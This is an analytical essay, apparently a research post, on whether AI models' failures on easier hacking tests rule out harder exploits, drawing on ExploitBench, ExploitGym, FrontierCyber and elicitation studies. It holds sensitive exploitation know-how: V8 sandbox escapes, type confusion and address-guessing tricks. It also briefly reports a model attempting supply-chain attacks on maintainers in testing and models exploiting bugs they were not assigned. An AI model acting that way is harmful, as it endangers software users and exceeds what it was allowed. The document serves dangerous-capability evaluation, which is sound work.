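Failure on an easier hacking task would rule out success on a harder one if hacking tasks formed a Guttman scale, in which anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. For example, pupils who can do long division can also multiply, and pupils who can multiply can also add. A pupil's total score is then enough to tell which items they passed, since a pupil who passed two of the three must have passed the two easiest.

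Three tasks have eight possible combinations of passes and failures, and only four fit the scale. With five tasks, 6 of 32 fit. Any combination in which a model fails an easier task and passes a harder one does not fit the scale.

Perfect Guttman scales are rare, and a scale holds only for a particular population. Tasks that form a scale for human students may not form one for language models, which learn from different material and in different ways.

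*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applies a statistical method to medical exam questions to flag models whose right and wrong answers do not follow the expected order of difficulty. Some models that were weak in a topic still correctly answered at least three very hard questions in it, ones that fewer than 20% of models got right. The method flagged most of these cases as anomalous, and the paper warns against treating such successes as real competence. That is sensible for an exam, where a model can guess. A working exploit is much harder to produce by luck, so a security evaluator cannot dismiss an unexpected success as easily.

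### Models that solve hard problems and fail easy ones

Language models can fail an easy problem and still solve a harder one, even when the easy problem is part of the hard one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, built pairs of questions in mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each hard question required everything the easy one did, plus something more. One easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows.

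They measured how often a model answers the easy question correctly when it has answered the hard one correctly. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, averaging 92.2% across the three subjects and 88.1% in coding. So when it solved the harder coding question, it failed the easy one about 12% of the time. This is a rough real-world counterpart to the invented 8% in the Bayes example.

For a rule-out, the rate at which a model solves the hard question after failing the easy one matters more, and it can be calculated from the coding results. GPT-4 Turbo solved 80.8% of the hard questions and failed 14.5% of the easy ones. In about 9.6% of all cases, it failed the easy question but solved the hard one. So when it failed the easy question, it still solved the hard one about two thirds of the time. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, did so only about 8% of the time, compared with 21% for hard questions in general.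 Failure on the easy question was therefore much more informative for the weaker model.

These figures count single answers, so they include occasional slips that further attempts might correct. GPT-4's mistakes in mathematics included misreading a question, using the wrong number and being distracted by unnecessary information. The two questions in a pair are also close in difficulty, and a model that can do something far harder might slip less often on the easy task. Yang and colleagues found that stronger models were usually more consistent, with some exceptions. They assumed that careful people would be fully consistent but did not test any.

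A broader study from the same year suggests that difficulty predicts failure on average but not in individual cases. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. Models generally did worse on questions that the researchers estimated people would find harder, but they also made mistakes on very simple ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

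The study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Zhou and colleagues later collected anecdotes of similar failures from newer systems, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, but these anecdotes don't show how often such failures occur.

Difficulty for people can be a poor guide to difficulty for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared 21 models with human students and found that questions that were hard for the students were often trivial for the models. If the same is true of hacking, a model might find parts of a full chain easier than human experts do and struggle with some beginner puzzles.

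Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect whether a model succeeds. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measured how reliably models follow instructions across near-identical prompts. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 scored 96% on ordinary accuracy and 88% on this stricter measure, while the smaller Qwen3-32B scored 83% and 40%. An evaluator who tries only one wording could therefore record a failure that another wording would have avoided.

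*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 4.5% of low-difficulty questions in Swahili, but 35.7% of medium-difficulty ones. On the harder questions, the model mostly reasoned and answered in a language other than Swahili, and the paper suggests that it did better because it switched to a more dominant language. The easy questions therefore seem to have tested the model's Swahili as well as its reasoning.

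Much stronger models still fail some simple questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions with a practical catch. In one, someone wants to have their car washed 50 metres from home and asks whether to walk or drive. Some models recommend walking because the distance is short, which leaves the car at home. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this kind of mistake only 54.8% of the time, and 8 of the 12 models did so less than 30% of the time.

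Wu and colleagues selected questions that made models fail, so these rates do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. They also found that when models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, the models could often supply the missing common sense once the misleading framing was removed.

There is also evidence that failures follow a more regular order of difficulty within narrow tasks. In *RELIC* (2025), models had to decide whether a string of symbols followed a given grammar. Accuracy fell to near chance as the grammars and strings grew longer, and the same examples were hard for most models. The exceptions were two small versions of GPT-4.1, which were biased towards answering yes. Failure on a short string is therefore fairly good evidence that a model will fail on longer strings of the same kind. CTF challenges and browser exploits differ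 in more than length, so failure on a CTF challenge is weaker evidence of failure on a browser exploit.

### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from psychology and linguistics to machines. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what someone does on a particular occasion. Babies, for example, seem to understand something about falling objects, because they stare longer, as if surprised, when researchers show them an object that seems to float without support. They still drop their toys, apparently because they lack the muscle control to show this understanding when they handle objects.

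Sometimes a failure does reflect a missing ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around people do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, and he still failed to learn its grammar. Once researchers have removed the physical obstacle, Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability. A failed hacking test is likewise stronger evidence of a missing ability once testers have removed obstacles such as a lack of tools.

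Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". They describe three things that can hide an ability: task demands unrelated to it, too little computation while the model is answering, and interference from another process inside the model. It can be hard to say which demands are unrelated. Researchers found that language models did worse on letter analogies with a scrambled alphabet, and took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version required counting positions, which models did badly without a programming tool. A hacking puzzle can raise the same dispute when a model correctly identifies the bug but makes an arithmetic mistake that a tool would have prevented.

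*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) recommends that evaluators look for a stable pattern across groups of similar tasks. A single failure might come from random variation, unclear wording or a grading program that misread the answer.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define capability more exactly. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. They count a model as trying whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at the task. A refusal would usually not count as trying, so it would be no evidence about whether the model could have succeeded.

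Test conditions include the prompt, how the software selects the model's output, and most of the surrounding scaffold. One success under good conditions can be strong evidence of a capability, although Harding and Sharadin require the success to be repeatable. A model lacks the capability only if no suitable conditions exist, and testers can't try every possibility.

Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. They point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that could not create it alone. Similarly, someone who already has a working exploit for the one stage a model cannot complete might use the model to build the rest of the chain, and testing the model on its own would not show this.

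Their definition depends on how reliably a model has to succeed. They note that this threshold varies, and that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single situation may be cause for concern.

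## Do exploitation skills form a ladder in which each step needs the one below?

Exploitation skills could form a ladder in two ways. A later step in an exploit may need something that an earlier step produces, such as the address of an object in memory. Or models that are good at the later step may always be good at the earlier one too, even though the exploit doesn't require it. A new model could be an exception to the second pattern but not to the first.

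Most of the evidence comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both published in May 2026.

### How far models climbed in ExploitBench

ExploitBench gives a model the patch for a known V8 bug and keeps V8's normal defences on. Lee and Brumley write that each of the benchmark's five tiers "strictly enables the next". Although the bugs are public, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of them against the version of V8 in use.

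A program checks every capability. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program stores a random number there and has the exploit fetch it. In the main runs, models submitted 429 exploits that relied on a fixed address. None earned credit, because the memory layout changes between rounds.

Lee and Brumley ran eight publicly available models and Anthropic's Mythos Preview three times on each bug. They counted a tier as reached if the model showed any capability in it during any run. The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage.

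| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside the V8 sandbox | Primitive outside it | Arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
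| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model could run the faulty code on nearly every bug, which takes little more than reading the patch. Four of the public models rarely or never got beyond triggering the bug. The other four built primitives inside the V8 sandbox for 10 to 16 bugs but almost never escaped the sandbox, which Cheng and colleagues call a "capability cliff".

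GPT-5.5 was the only public model to bypass the sandbox, which it did on two bugs. On one of them it also took control of execution, and it completed the exploit when Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's coding tool. In a post for Bugcrowd, the security company where he also works, Brumley writes that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around 50% of the bugs, a much higher figure that the paper's counts contradict.

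Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 18 bugs. Lee and Brumley write that it met no boundary inside the ladder, but they base this on the 21 bugs where it had already escaped the sandbox. It had primitives inside the sandbox for 35 bugs, so it escaped on 21 of 35, or 60%. It completed every other step on at least 86% of the bugs where it had completed the step before. Escaping the sandbox, the step that stopped the public models, was therefore the hardest step for Mythos Preview too.

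That pattern fits a ladder, but the models do not keep the same order from one tier to the next. Kimi K2.6 triggered more bugs than GLM 5.1 but built no primitives, while GLM 5.1 built them for three bugs. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the sandbox for more bugs than GPT-5.5 did, but only GPT-5.5 ever escaped the sandbox. These differences are small, and no model that was weak at the bottom of the ladder was strong at the top. Still, they suggest that evaluators should be careful about assuming that similar models will rank in the same order on a harder task. OpenAI made that assumption when it extended its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol to Terra and Luna.

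The public models' results also depended heavily on the type of bug. They did best on type confusions in WebAssembly, a compact low-level language that browsers run alongside JavaScript. In a type confusion, V8 treats one kind of value as another, such as a number as the address of an object. Lee and Brumley explain that the code involved is small and self-contained, so a model with the patch can follow the whole path from the bug to a primitive.

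Public models built no primitives from bugs in V8's just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which turns frequently used JavaScript into machine code while the page runs. To exploit one of these bugs, a model has to work out how several rounds of optimisation interact and when V8 will compile a given function. Mythos Preview's success depended much less on the type of bug. Its 18 successes included six WebAssembly type confusions, three bugs in the JIT compiler and related components, and nine bugs from an older group.

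An evaluator who tests a public model on one known bug could get a very different result with another. GPT-5.5 failed to build any primitive for 28 of the 41 bugs, but it took control of execution through a WebAssembly bug.

Models have since reached the top of this ladder. OpenAI's announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports an ExploitBench score of 100%. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, this score pools five attempts at each bug, and OpenAI warns that the model's prior exposure to old bugs may have inflated it. Astra scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with bugs from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Unless the newer bugs were much harder, Astra probably earned part of its original score by remembering the older bugs or similar ones.

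### Steps that a model can skip

If every tier needed the one below it, no model could show a higher capability without the lower ones. Lee and Brumley's tables contain no clear exception, but they give totals, which can hide exceptions. For example, Mythos Preview triggered 37 bugs and built primitives inside the sandbox for 35, so it could have built primitives for as many as four bugs that it was never credited with triggering.

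The scoring also hides exceptions. The totals combine three runs, and even within one run a model can earn marks from different exploits. A run also ends as soon as the model achieves arbitrary code execution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that such a run scores 16 out of 16. A model that skipped several steps would therefore still get full marks for them.

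One run that Lee and Brumley describe in detail departs from the expected order. Mythos Preview first earned credit for finding the addresses of objects and forging new ones, then for reading and writing memory inside the sandbox, and only after that for crashing V8, even though the crash belongs to a lower tier than these primitives. A well-controlled exploit doesn't need to crash the program, so a model that can build one may not produce a crash unless a test requires it.

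Lee and Brumley tell each model that the capabilities are independent and that it can pursue a higher one without first achieving every lower one. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that each tier strictly enables the next. They most likely mean that the tiers follow the order in which people usually develop an exploit, while the scoring lets a model take a different order.

Requiring a crash first works especially badly for JIT bugs. These usually make V8 produce incorrect machine code without causing a memory error at the time, so a crash detector may miss them. In an ExploitGym case described by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 started with a five-line script that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 worked out the cause, changed the script so that it read memory past the end of an object, and went on to run its own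 code. The V8 sandbox was off, and the model failed when the defences were turned back on. A tester who had first required a crash in the ordinary version might have dismissed the bug as harmless.

This case may also help explain why public models did so badly on JIT bugs in ExploitBench. ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers the bug, and ExploitBench does not. The models in ExploitBench may have been stuck at triggering the bugs, and some might have built primitives if they had been given such an input. This is a guess, because Lee and Brumley did not test GPT-5.4 and the bugs were not matched across the two benchmarks.

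Leaking an address is also useful but not always necessary. Three of ExploitBench's 16 marks are for discovering where parts of the process are in memory. Wang and colleagues found that some agents got past address randomisation in ordinary programs without a leak, by changing only part of an address and guessing the rest.

Other steps are unavoidable. An exploit for a given bug has to run the faulty code, and it has to redirect what the process executes before it can execute code of the attacker's choice. Running the faulty code is so easy that each of the nine models did it on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, so testing it would rule out almost no models. Redirecting execution is close to the top of the ladder, and Mythos Preview completed the exploit on every bug where it got that far, so a test of that step is nearly as hard as the full exploit. Most of the steps that would be convenient to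 test fall between these two, and those are the steps a model may find a substitute for.

### Failure on the assigned bug in ExploitGym

ExploitGym gives no partial credit, but it covers far more software. In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues turned the standard defences off and gave each model one attempt at each bug. The table shows how many bugs each model exploited as intended, with the share of each group in brackets, and how many flags it captured by any means.

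| Model | User programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total as intended | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (21%) | 38 (21%) | 12 (6%) | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (14%) | 27 (15%) | 22 (11%) | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7%) | 15 (8%) | 1 (1%) | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 0 | 12 | 18 |
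| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (1%) | 3 (2%) | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (1%) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags through a bug other than the one it was meant to use, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 this way. Wang and colleagues count these as failures because they want to compare models on the same bugs. But in each case the model achieved unauthorised code execution, which is what an attacker wants. About one in 11 of Mythos Preview's recorded failures, and about one in nine of GPT-5.5's, were successful exploits of a different bug.

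Usually the model came across a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. In rarer cases, it concluded that the assigned bug was not exploitable and looked for another by reading the source code or feeding the program large numbers of generated inputs. Some models therefore failed to exploit a bug they had been given, along with an input that triggered it, but then found and exploited a different one. Socket reports that in ExploitBench, Astra similarly failed to exploit an assigned bug and recalled a different known one.

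The count of 69 Mythos Preview successes that used a bug other than the intended one may be slightly too low. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 decided on its own whether each exploit used the intended bug. When Wang and colleagues compared the agent's judgments with those of human experts, the agent agreed with the experts on 56 of 58 exploits. In the other two cases, it credited the intended bug when the exploit had used another.

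Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that they thought only 60–70% of the bugs allow code execution, even with the defences off. If so, about 270 to 360 of the tasks are impossible as set. Mythos Preview failed 741 tasks in the official count, so impossible tasks could make up more than a third of its failures.

Wang and colleagues see a steep gradient in difficulty, with user programs easiest, V8 substantially harder and the kernel hardest. Their raw counts fit this, but ExploitGym has almost three times as many user-program bugs as V8 bugs. The three strongest models did equally well on the two groups when measured by the share of bugs they exploited. Human experts would expect V8 to be harder, since it is much more complex than most of the user programs. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows what share of each group is exploitable,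 and V8 is easier to attack when its sandbox is off.

The kernel results are clearer evidence against a ladder. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on user programs and V8, the two supposedly easier groups, but GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel bugs and Mythos Preview only 12. Wang and colleagues say the kernel is hard partly because many processes share memory, some bugs depend on precise timing, and there is very little feedback after a crash. Ranking the two models by their results on the easier groups would have put them in the wrong order for the kernel. The same approach would have been right about the weaker models, none of which exploited more than one kernel bug.

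The models also differed in which bugs they exploited. Mythos Preview failed on 29 of the 120 bugs that GPT-5.5 exploited, about a quarter. If the tasks formed a Guttman scale, it would have exploited all 120. Each model had only one attempt at each task, so luck accounts for some of the difference. Wang and colleagues think the models may also use different strategies or patterns of reasoning.

Wang and colleagues turned the defences back on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved without them. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. GPT-5.4 had exploited 15 V8 bugs without the defences but exploited none with them on. These results fit a ladder in which exploiting an undefended program comes before exploiting a defended one. But the researchers did not repeat the tasks that a model had failed, so the experiment could not have found cases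 where a model fails without the defences and succeeds with them on. Such a result would be odd for a single bug, though it could happen by chance when each model gets one attempt.

OpenAI uses 869 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks: 502 in user programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the kernel. It does not explain why the other 29 are missing. They come from all three groups, so OpenAI did not simply leave out one kind of target. Technical problems are a plausible reason, since trouble adapting CVE-Bench to its systems limited OpenAI to 34 of that benchmark's 40 tasks. The missing tasks are about 3% of ExploitGym, too few to affect a comparison between models much unless they were unusual.

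### One model's results on different tests

GPT-5.6 Sol took an unusually wide range of tests before its release in July 2026. OpenAI's system card reports the results side by side.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal CTF challenges | 96.7% |
| UK AI Security Institute's expert-level CTF challenges | 95.0% |
| Irregular's Atomic challenges, medium and hard | All 22 solved at least once |
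| CyScenarioBench, long attacks in several stages | 7 of 11 solved, 28% average success |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 5 of 44 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 10 of 77 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 4 of 67 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 9 |

FrontierCyber is Irregular's test of attacks on real, current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that each challenge has a definite security objective but no planted bug and no set path to follow. Some challenges require the model to discover a new vulnerability, and others require it to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. The published success rates for Sol were 11% on Easy, 12% on Medium, 5% on Hard and zero on Elite. (The Medium and Hard rates are slightly lower than the counts imply, and the system card does not say why.)

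Sol solved nearly all of the expert-level CTF challenges but failed on about nine out of ten of the real targets that Irregular considered easy. A high CTF score does not imply that a model can attack real products reliably, let alone build a full chain. Sol did not build a full chain on its own in OpenAI's test on hardened software.

A model that succeeds on 10% of real targets can still do more damage than one that solves 95% of puzzles. Sol's successes on FrontierCyber included a flaw in a widely used database system that let users with read-only access change and delete data, and another in a common mobile operating system that let a malicious app read other apps' private data.

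Part of the gap comes from work that CTF challenges leave out. Someone solving a challenge knows that a solution exists, but someone attacking a real product has to decide which of many suspicious crashes are worth pursuing. In its test of Sol, OpenAI found that the model had the most trouble with this. Sol searched widely enough, but it was poor at deciding which leads deserved a large effort, turning crashes into controlled primitives, and ruling out bugs that could only crash a program.

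High scores on older tests can also hide large differences between models. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked alike at first because both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym then showed a wide gap between the two in exploit development. Once most strong models pass an easier test, it is little help in predicting which of them might build a chain, though a failure would still be informative.

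### Difficulty for people and for models

Sol did much better on one test's "expert" challenges than on another test's "easy" ones, so the two tests clearly use different difficulty scales. Such labels compare tasks within one collection. An argument that a model failed "even the easy tasks" therefore depends on which collection the tasks came from.

The labels are unreliable within FrontierCyber as well. Sol did about equally well on Easy and Medium tasks. In a later version of the benchmark, Irregular tested Sol again alongside GPT-6 Astra, with these results:

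| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

Astra did much better on Easy tasks than on the rest, but it also did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. Sol did slightly better as the labels got harder, until it reached Elite. Only the Elite label has consistently matched its place in the difficulty order, and Sol's first Elite result is based on nine tasks. When a challenge requires finding a new vulnerability, the people who label it cannot know how hard that will be, or even whether a model could find one in the time allowed.

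Astra also did slightly worse than Sol on the easier Atomic suite. According to Irregular, Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, while Sol had solved all 22. Yet Astra more than doubled Sol's success rate on Hard real-world targets, which should not have happened if the tasks formed a strict ladder. The two misses could easily be bad luck or a quirk of the test, but an evaluator who had given Astra only those two challenges might have underestimated it.

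How hard a challenge was for humans used to be a better predictor of whether AI agents would fail it. The CTF benchmark Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in competition. Yan reports in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that no AI agent in the original tests solved a challenge that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes, so an evaluator could have predicted most failures from that time alone. The 11-minute cutoff no longer holds, since Mythos Preview solves almost the whole benchmark.

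Experts have also misjudged individual exploits. For one V8 bug in ExploitBench, the known exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed a more reliable approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and both had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview used that approach successfully, although no public information about the technique was available. Lee and Brumley describe this as one of several cases in which the model got much further up the ladder than experienced exploit researchers had expected. In such cases, it would have been wrong to conclude that a model could not build an exploit because experts found it too hard.

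### Does a model need to be good at CTF pwn challenges?

A pwn challenge and a full chain built on memory bugs both require the attacker to turn a small memory error into control of a program. It would be surprising if a model could do this in V8 but had none of the skill needed to do it in a program of a few hundred lines.

But some differences in conditions make the puzzle harder. Many pwn challenges provide only the compiled program, so the solver has to work out what it does from machine code. The challenge's author may also have blocked the usual techniques to force an unusual solution. Chrome's source code and change history are public. In ExploitBench, models could search V8's source, rebuild it with extra instructions that reported its internal state, and run several versions in a debugger. A model that reads source code well but machine code badly might fail the puzzle and still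 make progress on the browser.

That advantage applies mainly to open-source targets. Much of Windows is closed-source, so a chain that escapes Chrome through the Windows kernel may require reading machine code, as the puzzle does.

Real software also offers more routes to an exploit than a CTF challenge, because a CTF author normally intends one solution and a browser contains bugs of many kinds. Some full chains may need no memory corruption. The Pwn2Own escape from Microsoft Edge relied on logic bugs, and exploiting those requires understanding what each component trusts the others to do. A model could be good at that and bad at pwn challenges, so skill at these challenges is not strictly necessary for a full chain, although it may be necessary for most chains people have built.

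Lee and Brumley call CTF challenges "important but orthogonal" to their work because the challenges are usually constructed puzzles with known solutions. Taken literally, this would mean that failing a CTF challenge is no evidence about browser exploits. The results so far do not support that conclusion. Mythos Preview did best on ExploitBench and ExploitGym when those benchmarks appeared, and according to Epoch AI it had also come close to the maximum score on Cybench. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on both the expert CTF challenges and most levels of FrontierCyber.

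No published result shows a model that did badly on CTF pwn challenges but built a full chain, or even a complete exploit for V8 with its defences on. The nearest examples are much weaker: Astra's two missed Atomic challenges, GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on kernel bugs, and the exploits in ExploitGym that used a bug other than the assigned one. In all of these, the model was already strong on the easier tasks overall.

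The lack of a counterexample is evidence for the inference, but there have been few chances to find one. Very few models have built a full chain, and the strongest candidates are general-purpose models that are good at nearly every kind of programming. A smaller model trained specifically on browser bugs would be a much better test, because its CTF score might not reflect its skill with V8.

Evaluators also seldom look for counterexamples. Testing a model on a browser is expensive, so they tend to reserve it for models that have already done well on cheaper tests, as OpenAI's policy allows. If a model with a poor CTF score could build a full chain, evaluators would probably never find out. To learn how often that happens, they would have to give the browser test to some of the models that failed the CTFs.

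## How often does a failure reflect the test rather than the model?

Nobody has measured how often models fail exploitation tests they could have passed, because that would require knowing the best each model can do. Researchers have instead measured the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's result on a test and its result when someone used it better. They change one thing about the test, such as the time limit or the tools, and run it again. The gaps range from no change to an increase from 0 working exploits to 120.

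### Prompts and tools

The best-known gap dates from 2024 and involves Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with only an input that would exploit it, so it could not reason in writing, run the program or correct a near miss. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, considered this unrealistically difficult. In Project Naptime, they let models reason at length and gave them a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check of each answer.

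GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 100%, but extra attempts alone explain little of that gain. With the original prompt, the model scored only 20% over 20 attempts, all of it from partial credit.

Weaker models gained much less from the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21% in 20 attempts with them and 19% without. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% with the tools, but 72% after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it, an instruction missing from the original prompt.

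These models improved twentyfold on small programs, but that did not make them dangerous to browsers. Glazunov and Brand wrote that the models still needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Every program in the test contained a bug that the model could reach from the command line.

Newer tests already include most of what Naptime added, such as the debugger in ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley measured how much more they could get out of the models by comparing three set-ups:

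- In the standard set-up, every model worked through the same simple software, with no reminders and no help in managing a long history.
- In the coached set-up, the software told a model to submit something after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate its work once it had used 75% of its turns, and to carry on if it stopped early.
- In the third set-up, GPT-5.5 worked through Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

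The table shows how coaching changed the number of bugs, out of 41, on which five of the models reached each stage.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside the V8 sandbox | Primitive outside it | Arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
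| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Coaching helped GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 build primitives but halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's count. Part of Gemini's drop was technical, because failed connections to the model ended about three times as many of its runs early with coaching as without it. For the four models not in the table, coaching changed the number of bugs with primitives inside the sandbox by at most one.

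Mythos Preview achieved code execution on fewer bugs with coaching than without it. Cheng and colleagues report that it succeeded on 21 bugs across the standard and coached runs combined, which means it exploited three bugs only with coaching and five only without it. Combining the runs gave the model six attempts at each bug instead of three, so the increase from 18 bugs in the standard runs to 21 may be due more to the extra attempts than to the coaching.

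Codex let GPT-5.5 complete the one exploit it had almost finished in the standard set-up, in a run that cost $17.80. The only other model to succeed completed exploits for two bugs, according to Cheng and colleagues, who cite the benchmark's scoreboard. Codex also cut the average cost of an attempt from $51 to $10, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about five times as many attempts.

Lee and Brumley conclude that neither coaching nor managing long histories appeared to be the barrier, although both can save time and money. This is the best evidence against a large elicitation gap in browser exploitation. Even with better software, GPT-5.5 escaped the V8 sandbox on only one bug.

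However, their conclusion covers only modest improvements. They coached the models with three kinds of reminder and tried a vendor's tool with only one model. They did not train any model on exploits, run several copies as a team or combine the reminders with Codex. Irregular found that GPT-5.2-Codex had knowledge of the individual techniques in long attack scenarios but could not reliably put them in order, and wrote that other scaffolds might be needed to find the model's upper limit.

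### Compute and time

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of a few characters each, and evaluators usually limit how many a model can use in one attempt. Until late 2025 the limit seldom mattered on hacking tasks, because models got stuck long before they reached it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular then tried much higher limits, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models benefited from limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual, while older models gained less. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

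The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model succeeding 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and perhaps 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. The larger budget is cheap for exploit development. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so the $250,000 that Google pays for a top full chain would cover 25,000 such runs.

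McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed ten models' results on 71 CTF challenges and found that all ten, including o3, which was a year old by then, were still improving at 50 million tokens. They set a low bar, counting a model as improving if a tenfold increase in tokens would add at least one percentage point.

AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimates that the longest tasks on which the best models succeed 80% of the time grew from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the collection takes 12 hours, according to AISI. Lyptus Research found a similar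 effect at a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it 10 million tokens instead of 2 million.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. For example, AISI thinks The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

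Some models stop making progress well before they reach the time limit. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task in ExploitGym instead of the usual two. Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited about 15 bugs after half an hour and made almost no progress in the remaining five and a half hours. Mythos Preview was still exploiting new bugs well after two hours, without a clear plateau.

In two-hour runs, all seven models together exploited 190 different bugs as intended. Adding the six-hour runs raised the total to 239, and nearly all of the 49 extra bugs must have come from Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 stopped improving early. If the longer runs started afresh, some of the gain came from having a second attempt rather than more time. Even so, the two-hour limit clearly understated what Mythos Preview could do, though it had exploited 157 bugs in that time. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on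 36% of tasks but did not get a longer run, so nobody knows how much the limit reduced its count.

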